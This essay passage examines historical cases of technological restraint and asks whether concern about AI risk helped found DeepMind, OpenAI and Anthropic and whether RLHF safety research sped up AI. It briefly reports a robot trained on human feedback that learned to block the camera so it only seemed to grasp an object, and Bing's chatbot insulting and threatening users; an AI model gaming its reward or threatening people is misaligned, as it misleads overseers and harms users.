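Grace tries to avoid this problem by listing technologies that she thinks have substantial economic value and that people slowed over safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, genetically modified food, and much medical research. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She adds that progress can be slow even when nobody is trying to slow it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although hundreds of thousands of Americans were dying of bacterial illness each year. She concludes that economic forces are weaker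 than people commonly think.

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, the group that published Grace's essay, has studied three such technologies more closely. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* sets out rough estimates of what people gave up:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
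| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Infecting volunteers on purpose to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards had more to fear from approving a bad trial than from blocking a good one |

If these figures are even roughly right, social norms and regulation can hold back enormous gains. But whoever has to decide may not receive most of those gains. Vaccine makers could not have kept most of the value of ending the pandemic sooner, and much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air for everybody. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* identifies this as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show people resisting a strong temptation. Of the three cases, geoengineering is the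 hardest to explain this way. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), spraying particles into the upper atmosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year and be worth at least tens of billions a year to a large country acting for itself.

These examples also lack a rival who could exploit the restraint. A country that gives up nuclear energy pays more for electricity, but its neighbours don't gain power over it. Scientific races and arms races are closer to the situation AI developers face.

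### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until somebody had assessed the danger. They could not enforce this, but researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed riskier and barred the most dangerous ones. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its research grants.

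The pause lasted about seven months, and a scientist who observed it risked only that someone else would publish first. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but the field was small, and scientists who broke the rules could not claim credit for a discovery without revealing how they had made it. The rules then loosened as biologists found less danger than they had feared, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin made by genetically altered bacteria. The scientists had therefore changed how the technology developed and delayed it by a few months, but they had not prevented it.

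Norms within a scientific field can be powerful but fragile. AI Impacts reports that climate scientists long treated geoengineering as a forbidden subject, until one prominent figure broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. AI Impacts also doubts that such a taboo would work for AI, in which many people have already invested their careers. Berg later drew a similar lesson from his own field, writing that scientists should agree on rules early because it would be too late once company researchers dominated the work, as they already do in frontier AI.

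### Cloning and gene-edited babies

In 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned an adult sheep, Dolly. Many governments soon banned cloning human beings. The United Nations could not agree on a binding treaty and adopted a declaration instead in 2005. Even so, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Grace finds it notable that countries all avoided human reproductive technologies without an explicit agreement, even though she thinks these technologies would have made them more competitive. Barnett and colleagues believe that bans only delay the inevitable, but they raise human cloning as an apparent counterexample.

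Human cloning is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because it offered very little short-term benefit. A government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait at least twenty years for the children to grow up, and they might not be good at science. Early animal experiments also failed far more often than they succeeded. A private clinic could have tried human cloning without other countries noticing, but restraint could last without inspections because no government had much reason to fear being second.

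Editing an embryo's genes is more tempting, because it could in principle protect a child and that child's descendants from disease. Scientists broadly agreed that it was too early to try, but in November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and had not stopped him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, even though the government could have celebrated a national first. The norm failed to prevent the experiment, but the response probably discouraged others from repeating it. That may not last, as start-ups in the United States began raising money in 2025 for research on editing embryos.

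### Nuclear tests and the spread of the bomb

Nuclear weapons offered a much larger advantage, and the states that wanted them were enemies. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing them in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the others followed. In 1963, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests from a distance with instruments that picked up blast waves and radioactive dust. Small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left underground tests legal.

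They gave up little as a result. All three kept designing new weapons, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. But the treaty greatly reduced the radioactive dust that people breathed and ate, and its first signatories kept to it. France and China refused to join and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A 1996 treaty that would ban all tests has never come into force, yet over the next quarter-century monitors detected nuclear explosions only by India, Pakistan and North Korea. By 1996 the older nuclear powers had long experience of testing and could use computer simulations to maintain their weapons.

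Some countries were asked to give up far more in the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of civilian nuclear sites. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it now. According to Verfassungsblog, countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

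This is the best evidence in the record that states can pass up a great military advantage. Many that did, such as West Germany and South Korea, had American protection, and Washington pressed several of them to stop. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, when the threats it feared had receded and its government wanted to end its isolation. In the terms of the earlier models, somebody had usually changed the payoffs. The checks were imperfect. Inspectors missed a secret Iraqi programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make, and a country that tries usually has to build large plants and buy specialised equipment.

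Meanwhile, the leading powers built tens of thousands of warheads. Non-proliferation is therefore poor evidence that the front-runners in a race will stop, but it suggests that they can cooperate to limit the number of competitors even when they agree on little else.

### Biological weapons and the Soviet deception

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than any nuclear agreement, since it banned a whole class of weapons for everyone who joined. President Nixon had renounced these weapons in 1969. He gave up little, because the United States had nuclear weapons for deterrence, and germs are hard to aim and may infect the side that uses them. Biological weapons are also cheap, so developing them risked showing poorer enemies how to do the same.

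The convention had no system of inspections. One would have been difficult to design, since studying a disease to make a vaccine takes much of the same equipment and knowledge as studying it to make a weapon. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. AI Impacts calls the programme the best example of a government doing in secret what strong norms forbid.

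Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In an assurance game, that belief is enough to make a player race. The United States did not return to making biological weapons when it learned of the deception, probably because it had a nuclear arsenal and so the Soviet programme had not put it at much of a disadvantage. A state with no other means of deterrence might have started making them again.

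### Leo Szilard and the German bomb

Within a single year, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to hold back the development of the atomic bomb and then to speed it up. He had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and persuaded the British navy to keep his patent secret. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, he saw that a bomb might be possible and asked physicists in other countries not to publish results that could help Germany build one. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in spring 1939 it reported that a splitting atom releases several neutrons, which made a chain reaction look plausible. Within weeks, German scientists were writing to their government about the military uses of uranium.

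Secrecy became common among physicists in the United States in 1940, after the war had begun. Journals recorded when a paper arrived but delayed publishing it, so its authors could still claim credit later. Grace suggests a similar arrangement for AI research. The results that Szilard's group withheld included the finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a discouraging result from their own graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Some historians think Germany lost valuable time because of this secrecy, but others point out that German officials knew purer graphite might work and were deterred by the expense.

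In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to draft. It warned that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia. Roosevelt set up a committee with a first budget of $6,000, but the American project grew slowly until 1941, when British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible. The letter got the American government involved early, but the British report might have persuaded Washington by itself, so it is hard to say how much the letter changed.

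Szilard's fear was reasonable in 1939, but Germany never came close to building a bomb. In 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and cut back its support, and German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. American investigators worked this out in late 1944 from papers found in Strasbourg. The American effort, by then called the Manhattan Project, employed more than 100,000 people and did not slow down. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left because his reason for joining no longer applied. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first bomb test, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. Szilard had organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender, but the petition never reached President Truman. Einstein later said he would have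 done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

A critic could use this story to support the backfire claim, because people who feared a dangerous technology helped create it to beat a rival who was barely competing. But nobody in 1939 could see how the German work would turn out, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been disastrous. The decision to continue after 1944 is easier to criticise. The evidence had changed by then, but the project had its own momentum, and its leaders had found other reasons to finish.

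### How AI compares

Rivals who held back successfully usually had something else to rely on. The nuclear powers that signed the 1963 test ban treaty gave up atmospheric tests but kept their bombs, and the United States still had nuclear weapons when it gave up germ weapons. A frontier AI developer that stopped building more capable models would give up its main product. The nearest equivalent to the 1963 treaty would be an agreement among developers to drop one dangerous practice while still competing in other ways.

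AI Impacts expects that companies will also be able to capture more of the value of AI than they could with nuclear power or geoengineering. Verfassungsblog notes that people have found it easier to abandon a technology when the route to it was long and uncertain, when there was nothing to sell along the way, or when a single institution controlled the work. By contrast, several AI developers are selling each model while they build the next.

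Checking on a rival's AI work is partly like checking for nuclear weapons and partly like checking for biological ones. Companies still train the most capable models in enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide, using specialised chips that come from only a few suppliers. An inspector could count the chips, as nuclear inspectors count the machines that enrich uranium. But AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine, much as a vaccine laboratory can be hard to tell apart from a weapons laboratory. Rivals could therefore verify a limit on the size of data centres more easily than a promise not to train a particular kind of model.

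A dangerous AI model, once built, may be harder to keep from spreading than nuclear weapons were, because a thief can simply copy software, while someone who steals uranium still has to make it into a bomb. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* includes the argument that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation. If so, restraint would have to come before the dangerous model exists, when people have the least proof of the danger.

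Accidents can supply that proof, but people do not always draw the lesson experts want. AI Impacts observes that opponents of nuclear power still cite accidents decades later, and that much of the public saw Chernobyl as a reason to abolish reactors, though it was also a reason to design them better. The strict rules that followed public opposition made American plants far more expensive, so companies built fewer of them and learned less about building them cheaply. AI developers might lose less of this learning, because they can improve a model without releasing it.

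Past restraint succeeded despite some violations, and this is where the record is least reassuring for AI. Non-proliferation counts as a success although nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the norm against editing embryos survived He Jiankui's experiment. Most technologies do more harm as more people use them, but AI Impacts raises the possibility that a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world. In that case, rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would not be enough.

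## Did concern about AI risk help start the companies that now compete?

Some critics think fear of AI helped start the companies now competing to build it. Landau-Taylor makes this charge most fully in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). He argues that people who warned that AI could destroy humanity also persuaded technologists that superintelligent machines were possible and would be immensely powerful, which inspired the founding of the leading AI companies. He adds that the same people supplied much of the early money and staff, and that their leaders knew in 2013 that this might happen.

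Landau-Taylor doubts superintelligence is coming soon, so he judges these people by their own aims. His essay is polemical, and some of its details are wrong. But Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made many of the founders' emails public, and grant records and investors' recollections cover much of the remaining history.

### DeepMind's first investors

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small research charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The "singularity" is a supposed moment when machines begin improving themselves so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. Hagey (2025) recounts in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky first wanted to hasten this moment and only later came to fear it. The investor Peter Thiel funded the institute's conference,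 the Singularity Summit.

In August 2010, Demis Hassabis, a London neuroscientist and former games designer, spoke at the summit about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program that could do any intellectual task a person can. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Thiel. Shane Legg, who was starting DeepMind with Hassabis, introduced him to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced both men to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) reports that Hassabis then went to a party at Thiel's house and talked to him about chess. Hassabis officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010, and Thiel put up £1.4 million of the first £2 million.

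These accounts agree that Yudkowsky's circle connected DeepMind with its main early investor. It is less clear whether fear of AI motivated the investment. Hodson reports that Thiel told the 2009 summit he worried less about a robot uprising than about the singularity taking too long, because the economy needed new technology. If he meant it, he wasn't investing to make AI safer, so his investment was not an intervention in the sense used here. The institute had brought together people who feared AI and people who were eager for it. Some were both, including Legg, who was already building AI in 2011 when he called it his number one risk for the century.

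Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, fits the charge better. In March 2009, he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in an airport restaurant and came away worried, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He later invested in DeepMind and joined its board, hoping to "displace money that doesn't care". Landau-Taylor calls him a critical early investor, but Tallinn has since said that his fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company and joined only from the second round, so his money helped DeepMind grow but did not get it started.

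### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014. That August, Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about how advanced AI might end humanity, and said AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together in Puerto Rico.

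Landau-Taylor treats this conference as the immediate inspiration for OpenAI. He points out that Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, signed the conference's open letter on AI safety and helped found OpenAI within the year. The conference may have helped to start OpenAI, but this is a guess, because he cites no evidence that anyone proposed a company there or that either man would have acted differently without it. He also describes the institute as funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, but that funding didn't begin until that August, so it did not pay for the conference.

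The founders' emails are much better evidence. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the message, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Altman treated his belief that AI could not be stopped as a reason to build it before the people he least trusted with it.

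Musk was afraid of DeepMind in particular. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes his message that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. Two of his co-founders, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, later reminded him of his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". The founders announced OpenAI in December 2015. DeepMind also saw the new laboratory as a threat. Altman wrote at the time that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers".

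The emails are strong evidence that fear of a dangerous technology in the wrong hands helped start OpenAI. It is less certain how much of that fear came from Yudkowsky's circle. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know, and his statement supports Landau-Taylor's claim better than any of the evidence about the conference.

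Musk's testimony at the 2026 trial is weaker evidence than the emails, because by then he was suing his co-founders and running a competitor. Fortune (2026) reports that he said OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist". In Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk says he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived. This is Musk's own account of a private conversation. The Decoder reports that Musk also told the court he had come up with the idea for OpenAI, recruited the key people and provided all the initial funding. Altman's email of May 2015 casts doubt on Musk's claim that the idea was his, unless the two had already discussed it.

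On 18 May 2026, the jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI because he had sued too late, and did not decide whether the company had betrayed its nonprofit origins, according to Fortune (2026). Musk had testified that the only way to stop AI "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit. Meta is the only one of the five main American frontier developers without a founder who publicly warned that AI might be catastrophic.

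### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, which would let Karnofsky encourage research on keeping AI safe and analysis of future policy problems. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

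Open Philanthropy did not discuss in this explanation whether the grant might speed up AI development. It may have done so privately, since it wrote that it could not communicate its full thinking. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The people assessing the grant were therefore very close to people who stood to benefit from it, though this doesn't show that the judgement was wrong.

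Some people objected straight away. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a blog post from spring 2017, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It argued that if OpenAI did not need the money, it gained the approval of a respected funder of safety work instead. That approval might have helped OpenAI recruit people who would otherwise have stayed away, but nobody has measured this.

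The $30 million grant came too late to start OpenAI, which was already more than a year old. OpenAI (2024) says that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which would make the grant roughly a fifth of the total. Defenders of the grant say that without it OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round sooner and set up its for-profit arm before 2019. If so, the grant may have slowed OpenAI's move towards commerce. Critics reply that training new kinds of models is risky, and that the grant paid for more attempts before OpenAI had to impress a large investor such as Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019. Both accounts are plausible, but they are guesses about what investors would have done.

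The grant's benefits are just as hard to see. It was meant to work through influence, but there is very little public evidence that it had any. Defenders say Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance, but that legal restrictions prevent them from giving details. Helen Toner, who took Karnofsky's board seat in 2021, later took part in the brief dismissal of Altman.

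### The founding of Anthropic

At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei left OpenAI, where he had helped lead the work on its large language models. He and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that they left partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. Dario Amodei has since described a disagreement about how to develop AI responsibly, and has said that it is better to pursue your own vision than to keep arguing with someone else's. Safety was very likely part of the motive, but only those involved know how much it mattered compared with ambition and personal conflict.

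As soon as Tallinn heard about the departure, he contacted Amodei. He led Anthropic's first large funding round. Semafor puts the round at $124 million, while NFX's investor database, *Investing Profile*, lists it as $120 million in May 2021. Tallinn was pleased that a company focused on safety would exist. He also thought at the time that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed up development, but he invested anyway.

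Landau-Taylor says that Anthropic soon received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) The amount is right, but the money came about a year after the first round and bought non-voting shares. He also exaggerates when he claims that the household of Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei controls Anthropic, since the company has other founders, a board and many outside shareholders.

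Anthropic soon took money from Google, the company that OpenAI's founders had set out to beat. In February 2023, Google announced a partnership with Anthropic and a $300 million investment, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*. Hassabis had reportedly also invested his own money early on, but this claim rests on unnamed sources and AI Directory's second-hand account of a Financial Times report.

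### The warning in 2013

Landau-Taylor says he saw the danger before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2013, he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, why they thought raising awareness of AI risk would help, when it might inspire people to build AI faster. By his account, both knew the argument and agreed that they might well make things worse, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm.

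Landau-Taylor is the only witness to these conversations, and he described them 12 years later. It is plausible that the leaders knew the argument, because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published their model of an AI race in the year the conversations took place. Landau-Taylor also admits that he and others expected the wrong kind of race. They imagined safety researchers racing to beat foreign projects, as in the Space Race, but the race that developed was between American companies competing for profit.

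Saying that a campaign could plausibly backfire is a much weaker prediction than saying that it probably will. Still, if Landau-Taylor's account is right, the leaders knew the campaign might backfire, and they should have had some reason to expect it to do more good than harm. What they knew doesn't affect how much acceleration the campaign caused, which depends on what would have happened without it.

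### Would others have built the same systems?

Few investors wanted to fund AGI when DeepMind was looking for money in 2010, and the trouble Hassabis took to reach Thiel suggests that he did not have many alternatives. A second *Book review* of Mallaby's history says that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the bet was unfashionable, and that he stopped in late 2012 because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind therefore depended on unusual investors for only about two years. Without them, the company might have started later or not at all. But Google was already hiring the field's best researchers before it bought DeepMind. In 2013 it bought the start-up of Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, one of whom was Sutskever, after their image-recognition program had won a major contest.

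DeepMind also did not lead the development of today's chatbots. Around 2019, it underestimated the gains from making models larger and fell behind for a while, according to the same review. It may have affected the race more by alarming Musk. But Altman's email was about Google, and Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Even without DeepMind, Google might have frightened Altman and Musk enough to start a rival.

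OpenAI is the best case for the backfire claim. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to invest heavily in making such models bigger. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her history of OpenAI that Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, responded to OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020 by urging colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not adopt the plan until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and they saw it as a threat to the business. Meta's leaders also turned down researchers who wanted to follow GPT-3. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have got $1 billion for such an expensive technology before ChatGPT showed that people would pay for it. Hao concludes that other companies, even in Silicon Valley, did not commit unlimited money to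 large models before ChatGPT.

Barnett and colleagues estimate that the world had enough computing power for GPT-4 two years before OpenAI trained it. Several richer companies could have trained such a model in that time but did not. This suggests that one determined company can affect the timing, though two years is also short enough to fit Barnett and colleagues' view that technologies are developed soon after they become possible.

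Other developers also appear to have been close behind OpenAI. Google announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, months before GPT-3, but did not release it to the public. Two of the researchers who built it left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which did not grow out of concern about AI risk. The company opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. By then Google had also trained language models larger than GPT-3, although OpenAI's success may have encouraged it to do so.

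Without OpenAI, people would probably have started using capable chatbots a few months to a few years later than they did. Some critics guess a few years, and nobody can rule that out. The rush of investment that followed ChatGPT seems less likely without OpenAI, because Google had comparable technology but was in no hurry to sell it. OpenAI probably did more to start the public race than to make it possible to build such a model sooner.

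Tallinn argues that his money made little difference to whether Anthropic existed. Its founders had just helped build GPT-3, and he thinks ordinary venture capitalists would have funded them if he had not, perhaps at a higher valuation. He concedes that investors known for caring about safety might have helped the company recruit its first staff.

The founders' decision to leave OpenAI would have been harder to replace than Tallinn's investment, but its effect on the speed of AI development is unclear. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team makes a race more dangerous. But Anthropic's founders were already working for one of the competitors, and if they had stayed, OpenAI might have moved faster and had a larger lead. OpenAI released ChatGPT without them. Anthropic has contributed more to the race since then, as it has caught up with OpenAI, and in the same model a leader with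 a narrow lead takes less care.

Tallinn's argument has a weakness that applies to all three companies. Any one investor or researcher can reasonably say that someone else would have stepped in. But if everyone who fears AI reasons this way, together they may provide a company's first money, several of its best researchers and its reputation for responsibility, and these would be much harder to replace all at once. Tallinn called a critic's version of this objection fair if one judges the policy of a group of similar people rather than a single act. He still thinks the world would not obviously be better if he had refused, and he spends his gains on safety work.

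### Did the founders' concern change what they built?

Defenders of these companies argue that if Google, Facebook or a hedge fund had developed the technology without anyone in charge who worried about it, the same models might have arrived a little later with much less attention to their dangers. The founders' concern affected how they set up their companies. When Google bought DeepMind, the two companies signed an agreement that gave an ethics board control of any future AGI, according to a source of Hodson's. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has since published, Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

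Such terms are much easier to write than to keep when money is short. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit so that profit would not drive its decisions, but they soon concluded that building AGI would cost far more than they had expected. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money.

Some evidence suggests that concern about AI risk affected when companies released products. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but held it back to work on safety problems. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic's caution may have kept one more product off the market for some months, but it did not stop the race from starting. This supports the futility claim, but also makes it harder to blame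 Anthropic for the events of 2022.

The companies have also paid for a great deal of safety research, including work on understanding what happens inside a model and on training it to follow written principles. Defenders are right to count this research, but some of it might have been done without the founders' concern about AI risk. Any company selling a chatbot to the public has commercial reasons to stop it from insulting or threatening people. In February 2023, Microsoft restricted its Bing chatbot within two weeks of launch after it insulted and threatened users. Research into whether a future system might deceive its makers has less immediate commercial value, so it is a more convincing example of work that the founders' concern added.

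Investing in the companies does not seem to have given worried people much control over them. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their most advanced work for six months. Anthropic did not sign, even though Tallinn had led its first funding round and helped to found the institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen, but said his original plan to steer AI by investing in the companies that build it had failed.

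## Did safety research speed up the systems it was meant to make safe?

The new companies used some of their safety researchers' methods in their products, which made the products easier to sell. This is a capability externality, a gain in what AI systems can do that results from work meant to make them safe. It can arise because many faults that could become dangerous also make a model less useful now. For example, a model that misunderstands what people want might one day do serious harm and is already a poor assistant, so one fix can address both problems.

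### Training models on human feedback

The best-documented example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score under a rule written by a programmer. A slightly wrong rule can teach the program to do something nobody wanted. DeepMind (2017) said that how to tell a system what people want was one of the central questions in AI safety, and its safety team worked with OpenAI's on a method that didn't need a programmer to write the rule.

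OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised whatever the reward model scored highly. This took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand, which produced a clumsier flip. Their method could also reward behaviour that only looked right, a weakness that still worries people. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it.

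*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes programs trained with human judgements on only about 0.1 per cent of what they did. Safety researchers want supervision to take this little human effort, and so does any company that wants to train a useful product.

To train a chatbot in this way, a developer usually takes four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the language model learns to imitate them.
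2. The model gives several answers to the same request, and people rank them.
3. A reward model learns to predict the rankings. If it gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 means 88 per cent.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

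GPT-3 had learned only to continue a piece of text. Asked to explain the moon landing to a child, it might reply with a list of similar requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that after OpenAI retrained GPT-3 with RLHF, raters preferred its answers to the original's 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred the answers of a retrained model with only 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. AIwire (2022) quoted OpenAI as saying that the new models were more truthful and less toxic, and did no worse than GPT-3 on academic tests. RLHF therefore seems mainly to have made GPT-3's existing knowledge easier to use, rather than adding to it. In January 2022, OpenAI made these models the default for its customers and said this was the first time its alignment research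 (work on making AI do what people intend) had gone into its product. ChatGPT, which used the same method, followed ten months later.

### How much time did it cost?

Critics argue that RLHF removed the main obstacle to selling language models. Christiano, who had led much of the work at OpenAI, answered them in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had wanted to build more ambitious methods on top of RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He thinks researchers could not have studied such methods properly, or learned where RLHF fails, until the basic version worked. He also thinks other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well.

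His "wild" guess is that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He was a main participant judging his own work, but his estimate isn't especially flattering, because he also guesses that he was among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI in those years.

A critic replying below the post thought the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but accepted an increase of 2 to 5 per cent after the critic explained that he was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year. Christiano thought that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic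 estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards powerful AI and feared a race between Google and Microsoft.

Two models that OpenAI offered in 2022 give some evidence of how much RLHF improved the product. One had learned by imitating highly rated answers, and OpenAI had trained the later one with RLHF. Christiano knew of comparisons that found a real but modest difference, though the models may also have differed in other ways. His critic pointed to threats made by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had launched it without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Both sides could be partly right. RLHF may improve the average answer only a little but do much more to prevent rare disastrous ones, which large companies worry about a great deal before they release anything.

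Suppose, as in the earlier grant example, that each year of lost preparation adds 3 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. Christiano's estimate of a few days would then add about 0.03 points. His critic's estimate, RLHF's share of 8 to 16 weeks, would add between 0.2 and 0.9 points. RLHF would have been worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than that, but nobody has measured how much it did.

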